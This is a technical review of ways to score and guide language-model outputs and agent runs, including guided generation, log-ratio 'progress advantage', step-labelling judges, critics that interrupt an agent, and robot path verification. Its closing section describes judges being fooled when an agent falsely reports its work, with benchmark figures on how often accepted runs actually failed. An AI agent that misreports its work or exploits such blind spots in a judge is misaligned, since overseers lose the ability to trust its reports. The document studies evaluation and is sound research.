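Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, had a large model guide a small one through mathematics problems. Their method, Chunk-Level Guided Generation, works as follows:

1. The small model samples k possible continuations of the solution, each L tokens long (20 in most tests).
2. The large model reads each continuation, or chunk, and computes the average log-probability of its tokens.
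3. The chunk with the highest score becomes part of the solution, and the others are dropped.
4. The process repeats until the solution ends.

In symbols, the score of a chunk c after the text h is

ℓ(c) = (1/|c|) · Σⱼ log π(cⱼ | h, c₁ … cⱼ₋₁)

where π is the large model. A second version subtracts the small model's score for the same chunk. Suppose chunk A scores −0.5 with the large model and −0.4 with the small one, while chunk B scores −0.7 and −1.2. The first version picks A, which both models find easy to predict. The second picks B, because its difference is +0.5 and A's is −0.1.

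The table shows the percentage of problems solved when Qwen2.5-32B guided Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32 candidates. Majority voting takes the most common final answer among 32 complete solutions.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, greedy | 55.6 | 52.8 | 19.1 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Majority voting | 79.7 | 63.0 | 26.1 | 34.2 | 4.4 |
| Best-of-32 by large-model likelihood | 80.7 | 52.6 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
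| Guided by a trained 72B step scorer | 92.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Guided by likelihood | 90.4 | 67.4 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 12.2 |
| Guided by likelihood difference | 92.5 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 50.8 | 13.3 |
| Large model alone, greedy | 94.8 | 78.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 16.7 |

The likelihood difference beat majority voting by 6 to 17 points and did about as well as the trained scorer or better. The results in the last two columns are less certain because those tests have only 40 and 30 problems. With a pair of Llama models, the difference method reached 83.9 percent on GSM8K, against 77.3 for the trained scorer. That scorer belongs to the Qwen family, which may have put it at a disadvantage on Llama's solutions. When a 72B model guided a 7B one, the trained scorer did better, averaging 65.2 percent against 63.7. Chegini and Feizi suggest that the two models were too close in ability for their probabilities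 to differ much.

The same likelihoods worked badly for choosing among finished solutions. On MATH, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 lowered best-of-N accuracy from 55.8 to 52.6 percent. Chegini and Feizi attribute this to scoring solutions only after they are finished, which can't help if they all went wrong early. But the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 71.0 to 83.8 percent over the same range, so the likelihoods must also have ranked wrong solutions above correct ones.

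Short chunks probably work because the large model's probabilities then determine nearly every sentence. With one-token chunks and enough candidates, the first version would reproduce the large model's greedy answer. The small model's gain therefore comes from the large model's ability, so the method doesn't help if the policy is already the strongest model available. It may not save much time either. With eight candidates on GSM8K, the method reached 85.7 percent and required the large model to score about 1,400 tokens per problem. The large model alone reached 94.8 percent by writing only 164 tokens per problem. Scoring existing text is faster per token than writing it, so the saving depends on how much faster it is.

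Chegini and Feizi tested only mathematics, and both models always came from the same family. Their method compares chunks of equal length because longer reasoning steps received higher average probabilities regardless of quality. This makes the method harder to apply to agents, whose actions can't all have the same length, since clicking "Buy" takes a few tokens and a search query may take many.

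### Confidence is a poor substitute

When no larger model is available, the obvious source of probabilities is the policy itself. *Self-certainty* measures how strongly a model's predictions concentrate on a few tokens, on the theory that they are more concentrated when the model is right. In Chegini and Feizi's tests, picking the solution with the highest self-certainty under the small model did worse than majority voting in 24 of 30 settings.

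A confident agent can also be wrong. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which measured agents on reasoning tasks, reports long runs in which the model was highly certain of its next tokens but reached a wrong answer. Certainty often rose after a tool returned its output, whether or not the final answer was correct. Confidence also depends on how common a piece of text is, so a model can give a correct call to an airline's booking system a lower probability than a fluent but useless sentence.

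### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Oh and colleagues correct for this by comparing two versions of the same model. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, they score an action a in state s by

log π\*(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s)

where π\* is the model after reinforcement learning and π_ref is the reference model, the version that this training started from. They call the result *progress advantage*. Text that is rare in general has a low probability under both models, so the subtraction removes much of that effect. What remains is how far training raised or lowered the action's probability.

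The formula has the same form as the one in Xia and colleagues' outcome-trained scorer, but it requires no further training because both versions of the model already exist. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) earlier used the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model to steer a larger model's text.

The mathematical argument starts from how reinforcement learning usually works for language models. Training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is called KL regularisation. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward after action a, less later penalties, if the policy is optimal from then on. In each state, the optimal policy chooses its probabilities to maximise

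Σₐ π(a | s) · [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the solution is

π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes them do so. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s)

Substituting this into the quantity being maximised gives a maximum of β log Z(s), which is the state's value V(s). The right-hand side is therefore Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of the action. β is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

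Take again the choice between buying a sneaker at once and opening its description first, with the same expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose that β is 0.2 and that the reference model buys 80 percent of the time:

| Action | Q | Probability before training | Probability after training | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.5 | 80% | 60% | −0.06 |
| Open the description | 0.7 | 20% | 40% | +0.14 |

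The state's value is 0.56, the trained policy's average reward of 0.58 minus a penalty of 0.02. Subtracting 0.56 from each Q gives the scores in the last column. The better action has the higher log-ratio, but the trained policy still buys more than half the time, so selecting the more probable action would give the worse one.

### What changes when the environment is random

Earlier work used the same log-ratio to recover the reward itself. The reward for a step is

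r(s, a) = β log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + V(s) − E[V(s′)]

where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. If each action has only one possible result, these values cancel when the steps are added up, leaving only the value of the starting state. That value is the same for every run at a task, so adding up the log-ratios ranks the runs correctly.

In a random environment, the next state can be better or worse than expected, so the values no longer cancel. Suppose that clicking on a shoe size leads to a state worth 0.9 if the size is in stock and 0.1 if it isn't, with equal chances. The expected value is 0.5, so the run gains or loses 0.4 by luck, and the log-ratio for the click doesn't reflect that gain or loss. The proof for the advantage still holds because Q already averages over the possible next states.

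This makes the log-ratio a good measure of decisions, but best-of-N selection is meant to find the run with the best outcome, even if that outcome was partly luck. Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzle games and used the log-ratio to choose among 128 runs from each of 64 starting positions. In Sokoban, where the result of each move is certain, it picked a successful run every time. In FrozenLake, where the intended move happens only 80 percent of the time, it beat random selection but stayed far below the oracle.

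### Choosing among eight runs

Oh and colleagues then tested the score on four agent benchmarks with two open models. BFCL has 200 tasks that require several rounds of tool calls, and AgentDojo has 97 tasks in email, chat, banking and travel. The other two benchmarks were 100 web shop requests and 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task and policy | Greedy run | Mean-of-8 | Self-certainty | Progress advantage | Oracle |
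|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Gemma4-4B | 19.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| BFCL, Qwen3.5-9B | 42.5 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| Web shop, Gemma4-4B | 32.0 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Web shop, Qwen3.5-9B | 21.0 | 26.4 | 22.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemma4-4B | 48.5 | 38.8 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.5-9B | 94.8 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline, Gemma4-4B | 34.0 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
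| Airline, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

Progress advantage beat random selection in all eight cases. On average, it closed 46 percent of the gap between random and oracle selection for Gemma and 58 percent for Qwen. It beat the greedy run in the web shop and on the airline tasks, tied with it on BFCL, and lost to it on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, the eight sampled runs were worse on average than the greedy run, and even the oracle only equalled it, so no scorer could have beaten it.

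Self-certainty did worse than random selection in all eight cases. Two versions of DeepConf, which measures confidence in particular steps, each did worse than random in six of the eight, but one of them tied with progress advantage at 72 percent on Qwen's airline tasks.

The trained reward models in the comparison were also weaker, but they had been trained on mathematics or ordinary chats. A separate web shop test with Qwen2.5-7B included AgentPRM, a scorer trained in that shop. Random selection reached 31 percent, AgentPRM 33 percent, and progress advantage 35 percent, which put it only two tasks ahead of AgentPRM. Training the policy further in the shop and using the new version in the log-ratio raised progress advantage to 38 percent.

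### The log-ratio against a prompted judge

Oh and colleagues also compared progress advantage with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they prompted to predict whether a customer-service run had succeeded. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Policy | Airline: Sonnet 4.6 | Airline: progress advantage | Retail: Sonnet 4.6 | Retail: progress advantage |
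|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.615 | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.899 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.519 | 0.739 | 0.864 | 0.715 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.715 | 0.799 | 0.656 | 0.664 |

The judge was clearly better on the retail runs of three policies, and the log-ratio was better on the airline runs of three policies. Retail tasks usually end with a definite action, such as a return or an exchange, which a judge can check against the request. Airline tasks involve more negotiation over the company's rules. Only the record of the run was inserted into the judge's prompt, so the judge had access to those rules only if the record included them.

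The airline results are also uncertain. Qwen3-14B succeeded on only 12 percent of the 50 tasks, and the 95 percent interval for its progress advantage runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement.

Oh and colleagues also did not get the most out of the judge. Their prompt asked for a verdict and a stated confidence before a short justification, so the judge could not reason in writing first, and they did not average over repeated readings. They left the judge out of the best-of-8 tests because of its cost, so the comparison covers predicting success across runs at different tasks and provides little evidence about choosing among runs at the same task.

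### How much the choice of formula matters

The log-ratio scores each token, and these scores must be combined into one score for the run. Oh and colleagues tried 25 rules for doing this, such as averaging the token scores in each step and then taking the worst step. The results above use whichever rule worked best for each task and policy, so they are optimistic. If 25 rules each picked runs at random and independently, the best would typically beat mean-of-8 by roughly 8 points on the 50 airline tasks. The real rules are not independent, so the gain from choosing the best one should be smaller, and Qwen's gain of almost 16 points in the web shop is too large to explain this way.

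With one fixed rule for all eight best-of-8 settings, progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight methods. But Oh and colleagues chose that rule by its results on the same settings, and they describe it in two ways. With a fixed rule for predicting success, Sonnet 4.6 ranked clearly higher than progress advantage.

The choice of rule may also explain part of progress advantage's lead over confidence measures. When Oh and colleagues chose from the same 25 rules for plain log-probability, the average AUROC was 0.68 using the trained model and 0.70 using the reference model. Progress advantage reached 0.73, while the confidence measures, with their standard rules, averaged between 0.51 and 0.56.

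### When the two models don't fit the theory

The proof requires the exact reference model used in training, which developers rarely release. Most of the tests instead used the base model, which has had no instruction tuning. The log-ratio then also reflects everything the model learned from imitating examples, such as a chat assistant's tone. In the Sokoban experiment, replacing the true reference with the base model reduced a perfect result to 4.1 points above random selection.

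The proof also assumes that training has found the optimal policy, which would shift probability towards better actions in every state. But in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning in the same states, and the trained version chose better actions in only 46.8 percent of states in a programming task and 42.8 percent in FrozenLake. After a deliberately inserted error, it did better in about two-thirds of states. If this holds for other models, the log-ratio may be more reliable when an agent is recovering from a mistake than when it is working normally.

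Other scorers based on log-ratios have been sensitive to wording and poor at judging individual steps. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such scorers on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These scorers relied more on exact words than scorers with a separate output layer did, and were less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, though they did well on new subjects. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that an older outcome-trained version was poor at finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, with an average score of about 25 out of 100. Progress advantage involves different training, so it may not share these faults to the same degree.

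This approach also requires token probabilities from both models, which rules out most commercial agents for anyone but their developers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to derive a reward from a single model's probabilities, without a reference model. The proof for this method assumes near-optimal training examples and an environment without randomness.

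An outsider could instead use an open pair of models to score another agent's runs. Oh and colleagues used the Gemma pair to score the airline runs of two Qwen models and obtained AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. However, comparing runs from different agents this way could be misleading. Zhu and colleagues added up the log-ratios over whole runs on Terminal-Bench, and the total for successful runs was about 228 for the trained model and 26 for the base model. Both sets of runs solved their tasks, so the difference reflects which model wrote them.

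## Does judging each step work as well as judging finished runs?

Untrained judges have mostly been less useful for scoring unfinished runs than for choosing among finished ones. Beam search, tree search and advice during a run all require scoring unfinished runs. In several of the successes, the judge had a checklist, a rubric or a plan to compare the work with.

### What a score for an unfinished run has to predict

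Suppose the agent in the web shop has opened the page of a sneaker with the right colour, a soft sole and a price below 90 dollars. The shoe isn't waterproof, but only the product description mentions this. A policy that always reads the description will go back, find a better shoe and get a reward of 1. A hasty policy will buy this one and get 0.75, and a policy that checks half the time will average 0.875. The unfinished run is the same in all three cases, so the judge can only score it correctly by predicting what this policy will do next. A trained scorer can learn that from the policy's earlier runs, but an untrained judge has to guess it from a few actions.

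The judge also has to predict how the environment will respond, since the better shoe may be out of stock. And it has to recognise useful detours, such as opening the page of the wrong shoe, which brings the agent no closer to a purchase but rules out a candidate. A judge that marks down every step without visible progress will favour agents that buy the first plausible shoe.

You can't reliably tell how a run will end from which steps were correct. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label every step in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. In failed runs on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, 64 percent of the steps were correct. In successful runs on HotpotQA, 14 percent were wrong.

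### How accurately do models label steps?

The runs in AgentProcessBench come from five policies and four sets of tasks: BFCL, HotpotQA, customer service (τ²-bench) and GAIA, which asks research questions that require web searches and files. Each of the 8,509 steps has one of three labels:

- **+1** if the step is correct and advances the task
- **0** if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link that returns an error
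- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful

After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

Fan and colleagues gave 20 untrained models the same prompt. They measured how many steps each model labelled correctly, and in how many runs it correctly located the first wrong step or correctly found none. The table shows a selection:

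| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 40.2% |

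The best result is close to human agreement. Two annotators gave a step the same label 89 percent of the time, and a separate group working without model suggestions matched the final labels 84 percent of the time. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well have reached that level of agreement.

Locating the first error is harder, and it matters more for an agent that is still running, because a warning would help most at that point. The scores of about 40 percent for the weakest models may also overstate their ability, because a judge that never finds an error still gets every flawless run right. Both of the models whose errors Fan and colleagues examined in detail gave too many steps a +1. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often mistook for good ones. Fan and colleagues explain that the usefulness of such a step often becomes clear only later,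 for example when the agent uses a fact it looked up.

The judges in this test read the complete run before labelling its steps, so they could see what happened after each one. A judge that has to decide during the run would see only the steps so far, so it would probably be less accurate.

The tool-use benchmark of Li and colleagues is closer to that situation, since its judges are given only the history before each decision. The best untrained judges were right about three-quarters of the time. They also used several models to guide best-of-8 search on two of the benchmark's task sets. Models with higher accuracy on the benchmark produced larger gains, and models that were right less than half the time often made the agent worse.

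### Using step labels to choose a finished run

Labels for individual steps can also help a judge choose among finished runs. Fan and colleagues tested this with eight runs for each GAIA task and four ways of choosing:

| Judge | First run judged successful | Judged successful, then best steps | Highest share of good steps | Most good steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 49.1% |
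| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 45.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 43.4% | 47.2% | 41.5% |

Taking the most common answer solved 49.1 percent of the tasks, and an oracle would have solved 77.4 percent. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so one task would account for about two percentage points.

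For the three stronger judges, step labels alone did slightly worse than a verdict on the whole run. Combining the two beat the verdict alone for all five judges. Part of that gain may come from breaking ties, because the verdict was a yes or no and the verdict-only method took the first accepted run. A finer score for the whole run might have helped as much.

Scoring a run by its number of good steps did worse in every row than scoring it by the share of its steps that were good, presumably because a count favours long runs. But a share can reward giving up early. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five policies, yet a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped before it could make further mistakes.

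The rule that an error invalidates the steps that depend on it also affected the choice. When Fan and colleagues told the judges to assess each step independently, the combined method fell from 64.2 to 50.9 percent for DeepSeek with reasoning and from 58.5 to 52.8 percent for Gemini. It rose from 49.1 to 52.8 percent for DeepSeek without reasoning, possibly because that model was not good enough at tracking how an error affects later steps.

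### Three uses of a judge, compared in JETTS

None of this shows whether judging steps leads to better results than judging finished work. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called JETTS to compare three ways of using a judge. It tests ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks, using answers from eight generators, the models that write the answers. All ten judges were language models fine-tuned for judging, and none of the tasks involved an agent.

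The first use was reranking, or best-of-N, in which the judge chose among ten answers, one of them decoded greedily. The second was beam search, in which each step was one line of a solution or program. The generator wrote ten continuations, the judge kept five, and the generator extended each of these twice. The third was refinement, in which the judge criticised an answer and the generator revised it up to nine times. The judge then chose among all the versions.

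For reranking and beam search, the score was

h = (judge's result − greedy result) ÷ (oracle's result − greedy result)

A judge that does no better than the greedy answer scores 0, and an oracle scores 1. For refinement, Zhou and colleagues divided the refined result by the greedy result and by the reranking result, and reported the lower ratio. A ratio above 1 means refinement beat both.

| Scorer | Reranking | Beam search | Refinement |
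|---|---|---|---|
| Trained process scorer, 7B | – | 0.195 | – |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge, 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Best trained outcome scorer | 0.113 | – | – |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 | – |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge, 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge, 12B | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.943 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | −0.020 | 0.015 | – |
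| Prometheus 2, 8×7B | −0.079 | −0.083 | 0.966 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis, 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Random selection | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

In reranking, two of the 70-billion-parameter judges beat the best trained outcome scorer, but all the smaller judges did worse than it. In beam search, every judge did worse than a process scorer with only 7 billion parameters. With random selection as the baseline instead of the greedy answer, the best judge closed roughly 31 percent of the gap to the oracle in reranking and 24 percent in beam search, while the trained scorers closed about 26 and 29 percent, respectively. The comparison between reranking and beam search is rough because the beam search tests left out instruction following, where the judges did best.

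The process scorer also took much less compute, since it needs ten scores for each line of the solution instead of at least 45 pairwise comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues had the generator complete each partial solution before the judge saw it, which should help if judges struggle with partial solutions mainly because they are unfinished. It helped seven of the ten judges in mathematics but only five in programming. Judges that were good at reranking tended to benefit, while weaker ones did better with the shorter, unfinished text. The good rerankers also tended to do well at beam search. For these tasks, general judging ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the solution was complete.

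Refinement never beat both the greedy answer and reranking. It beat one of them on some datasets, so the ratios below 1 don't mean that every revision made answers worse. The generators often stopped revising early, and the judges most often picked the original answer at the end. When Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions, they found judges praising wrong solutions for being easy to follow and criticising correct ones for small matters of style. Some of those criticisms led the generators to change right answers into wrong ones.

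JETTS includes one untrained judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhou and colleagues tested only at reranking. The answers it chose were much better than randomly selected ones, but only about as good as the greedy answer, which requires no judge. Fine-tuned judges of similar size were clearly better at instruction following and somewhat better at mathematics, but worse at programming, so training a judge on one kind of work can make it worse at another.

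### The same three uses with untrained judges

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They used two untrained judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 400 open-ended questions about medicine and science. The policies were two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model marked each final answer against the question's rubric, a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover or avoid.

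Choosing among finished answers helped in all 32 combinations of judge, policy, subject and number of candidates. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40.

For revision, the judge picked one to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. It then wrote specific feedback, and the policy revised its answer once. Scores rose in all eight combinations, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B always helped more than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B.

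Beam search was less reliable. Each step added one line, and the judge estimated the chance that the partial answer would lead to a good complete one "if the same policy continues naturally from it". The table shows scores out of 100. The first number in each heading is how many continuations the policy wrote at each step, and the second is how many the judge kept.

| Policy and subject | Judge | Single answer | 4, keep 1 | 8, keep 2 | 20, keep 5 |
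|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | GPT-OSS-20B | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
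| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, because both used the same judges, policies and questions. With four candidates, choosing among finished answers gained 7.8 points on average, while beam search lost about 1. With 20 continuations per step, beam search gained about 10 points on average, but Llama still did slightly worse on science questions than with a single unguided answer. Some of Llama's loss may come from the search rather than the judge, because the search stopped after 30 lines and could have cut off longer answers.

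The beam search results are consistent with JETTS. The best JETTS judges also improved on the greedy answer, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their scorer with a trained process scorer, which could have beaten it.

On revision, the two studies do seem to disagree, and there are several likely reasons:

- **The judges had the rubric.** They used it to choose the kinds of improvement, although not when writing the feedback. They also used it to select answers and to guide beam search. JETTS judges had to work out for themselves what was wrong.
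- **The standard was lower.** Zhang and colleagues compared a revision with the policy's first answer. JETTS also required it to beat choosing among ten answers.
- **The tasks were more forgiving.** An answer about a drug improves if it adds a missing side effect. A wrong proof usually needs someone to find the error.
- **The judges were much larger than the policies.** Their feedback could supply knowledge that the policy lacked.

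The reported comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from a second try. Separating the two would require asking the policy to revise without feedback. The rubric is the biggest difference between this setup and ordinary agent use. Someone who deploys an agent rarely has a list of the points on which its work will be graded, so an untrained judge would probably produce smaller gains in practice.

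### Interrupting an agent during a run

A judge that watches a single run can warn the agent, though it can't choose between candidates. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that these warnings can do serious harm even when they are accurate. Their critic was a small model trained to predict from a step whether the run would fail. On new tasks from its two training benchmarks, it rated a step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94 percent of the time.

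Up to three times per run, when the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's history. Each intervention came in two versions, with the critic's probabilities either raw or adjusted for overconfidence. The table shows the success rate without the critic and with the best of the four versions:

| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | Household tasks |
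|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic helped only on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed without it. Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

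p · r − (1 − p) · d

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89 percent of the time. The intervention turned about 12 percent of failures into successes (r) and about 56 percent of successes into failures (d), so the expected change in the success rate was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d but a failure rate of 50 percent, the success rate would fall by 22 points. Intervention helps only if the failure rate p is greater than d/(r + d), which is 82 percent in this example.

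Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic that predicted failure perfectly would have added only 4 to 8 points, because most failing runs still failed after an intervention. They recommend running a pilot of about 50 tasks to estimate p, r and d before using a critic. They suggest choosing among finished runs instead if interventions ruin more runs than they rescue, since this doesn't disturb the agent's work.

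This also explains why accuracy predicted the gains much better in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the scorer only selected among candidates. A warning, by contrast, changes the policy's input, and policies vary in how well they respond to that change. MiniMax-M2.1 recovered after 12 percent of interventions, compared with 25 percent for GLM-4.7.

The interventions in this study were very crude warnings that the agent would probably fail, with no explanation of why. More informative criticism has done better. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small trained critics pointed out errors, gave strategic advice and warned coding agents when their budget was running out, which helped six agents resolve 5.6 to 16.0 percent more issues on SWE-bench Verified. The critics learned from examples written by Claude Opus 4.6, and training them only on high-level advice was important. CADDIE's critics,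 which learned from whether their advice led to success, also produced large gains. Both results come from trained critics, so they don't show that an untrained judge would give equally useful advice.

In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that training isn't always necessary. Before each action, their agent wrote a short assessment of whether its run was making progress or had gone off track, then acted with that assessment in its context. The researchers designed the method mainly for training, but they also tested it on untrained models, comparing it with ReAct, a standard method in which the agent already reasons before it acts.

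| Policy | Household tasks | Science laboratory | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.2% → 21.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 4.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3% → 58.6% | 9.9% → 10.4% | 11.3% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2% → 55.5% | 3.1% → 10.0% | 7.8% → 13.3% |

Success rose in all nine cases, though sometimes by less than a point, and the smallest model's average score in the web shop fell slightly. Reflexion, a method in which the agent criticises a failed attempt and then tries again, did worse than the running assessments on the household tasks but better in the laboratory and the shop with all three policies. Reflexion gets extra attempts, so its better results there don't show that criticism works better after a run than during it. The running assessments' large gains on the household tasks show that an untrained model's assessments of an unfinished run can help, at least when the policy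 is weak and the task is simple.

### Scoring a robot's next movement

Robots have a strong need for step-level scores, because they can't take back a spill or a broken cup. Zhang and Shah, in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, describe a system called VERITAS that avoids asking a model to judge each step:

1. At the start of a task, an untrained vision-language model looks at the scene and identifies the objects that matter. A separate detector locates them in the image.
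2. The vision-language model draws a path across the image that the robot's gripper should follow.
3. At each decision, the policy proposes several short movements, usually five.
4. A program computes where each movement would take the gripper, and the robot carries out the one that stays closest to the path.

The model therefore plans once, and the judging is a simple geometric calculation that takes less than a millisecond. The score only has to show whether the next movement fits the plan, not predict how the policy will behave later. Web-Shepherd's checklist similarly replaces a vague question about progress with a comparison to something written in advance.

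In simulation, the system raised the success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points over four tasks. Zhang and Shah also tested it with two policies on real robots, with 50 attempts per task. One policy's success rate rose from 36 to 56 percent when putting a computer mouse into a bowl, and from 34 to 60 percent when putting a marker into a mug. A trained value function reached 46 and 48 percent on these tasks. Zhang and Shah report an average real-world gain of 35 percent, but their chart shows a gain of about 21 points across the four tasks.

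The path the vision-language model draws explains only part of the benefit. In simulation, a simple set of hand-written rules also improved the policy and, on average, beat the trained value function. Good proposals mattered too, since PIVOT, an earlier method that picks among basic movements without a trained robot policy, never succeeded at any of the four real-world tasks. VERITAS can't change its plan during a task, so Zhang and Shah expect it to have trouble when the scene changes quickly.

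## What must the judge see to tell a good run from a bad one?

A judge can catch a mistake only if what it reads contains evidence of the mistake. Suppose an agent finishes the sneaker task and reports that it bought a waterproof shoe with a soft sole, but the sole is actually hard. A judge that reads only this report can't detect the error. It could find the error by checking the product description, but if the agent never opened that description, even the complete transcript won't include it, and the judge would have to open the page itself.

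| Judge's input | Failures it can reveal | Failures that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Skipped steps, ignored error messages | Anything the agent never looked at, or one bad line among thousands |
| Shortened transcript | Mistakes in the part that remains | Mistakes in the part that is missing |
| Summary of what changed | Clicks and commands that had no effect | Details that the summary leaves out or gets wrong |
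| Screenshots | A wrong page, an option left unselected | Changes that don't appear on the screen |
| Final files or database | A missing or incorrect result | Harmful steps along the way, side effects elsewhere |
| Results of the judge's own checks | Work that looks right but fails a test | Requirements that no check covers |

### When the judge believes the agent

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,302 runs by four web agents. The tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from shopping to office software. Six experts labelled the runs as successes or failures. On a subset that two people labelled, they agreed 89.3 percent of the time.

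Most of the judges read the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and the final page. They received the page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text version that lists its buttons, links and other elements. Lù and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, and *recall*, the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision of the 12 judges, at 69.8 percent, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. Its recall was 83.1 percent.

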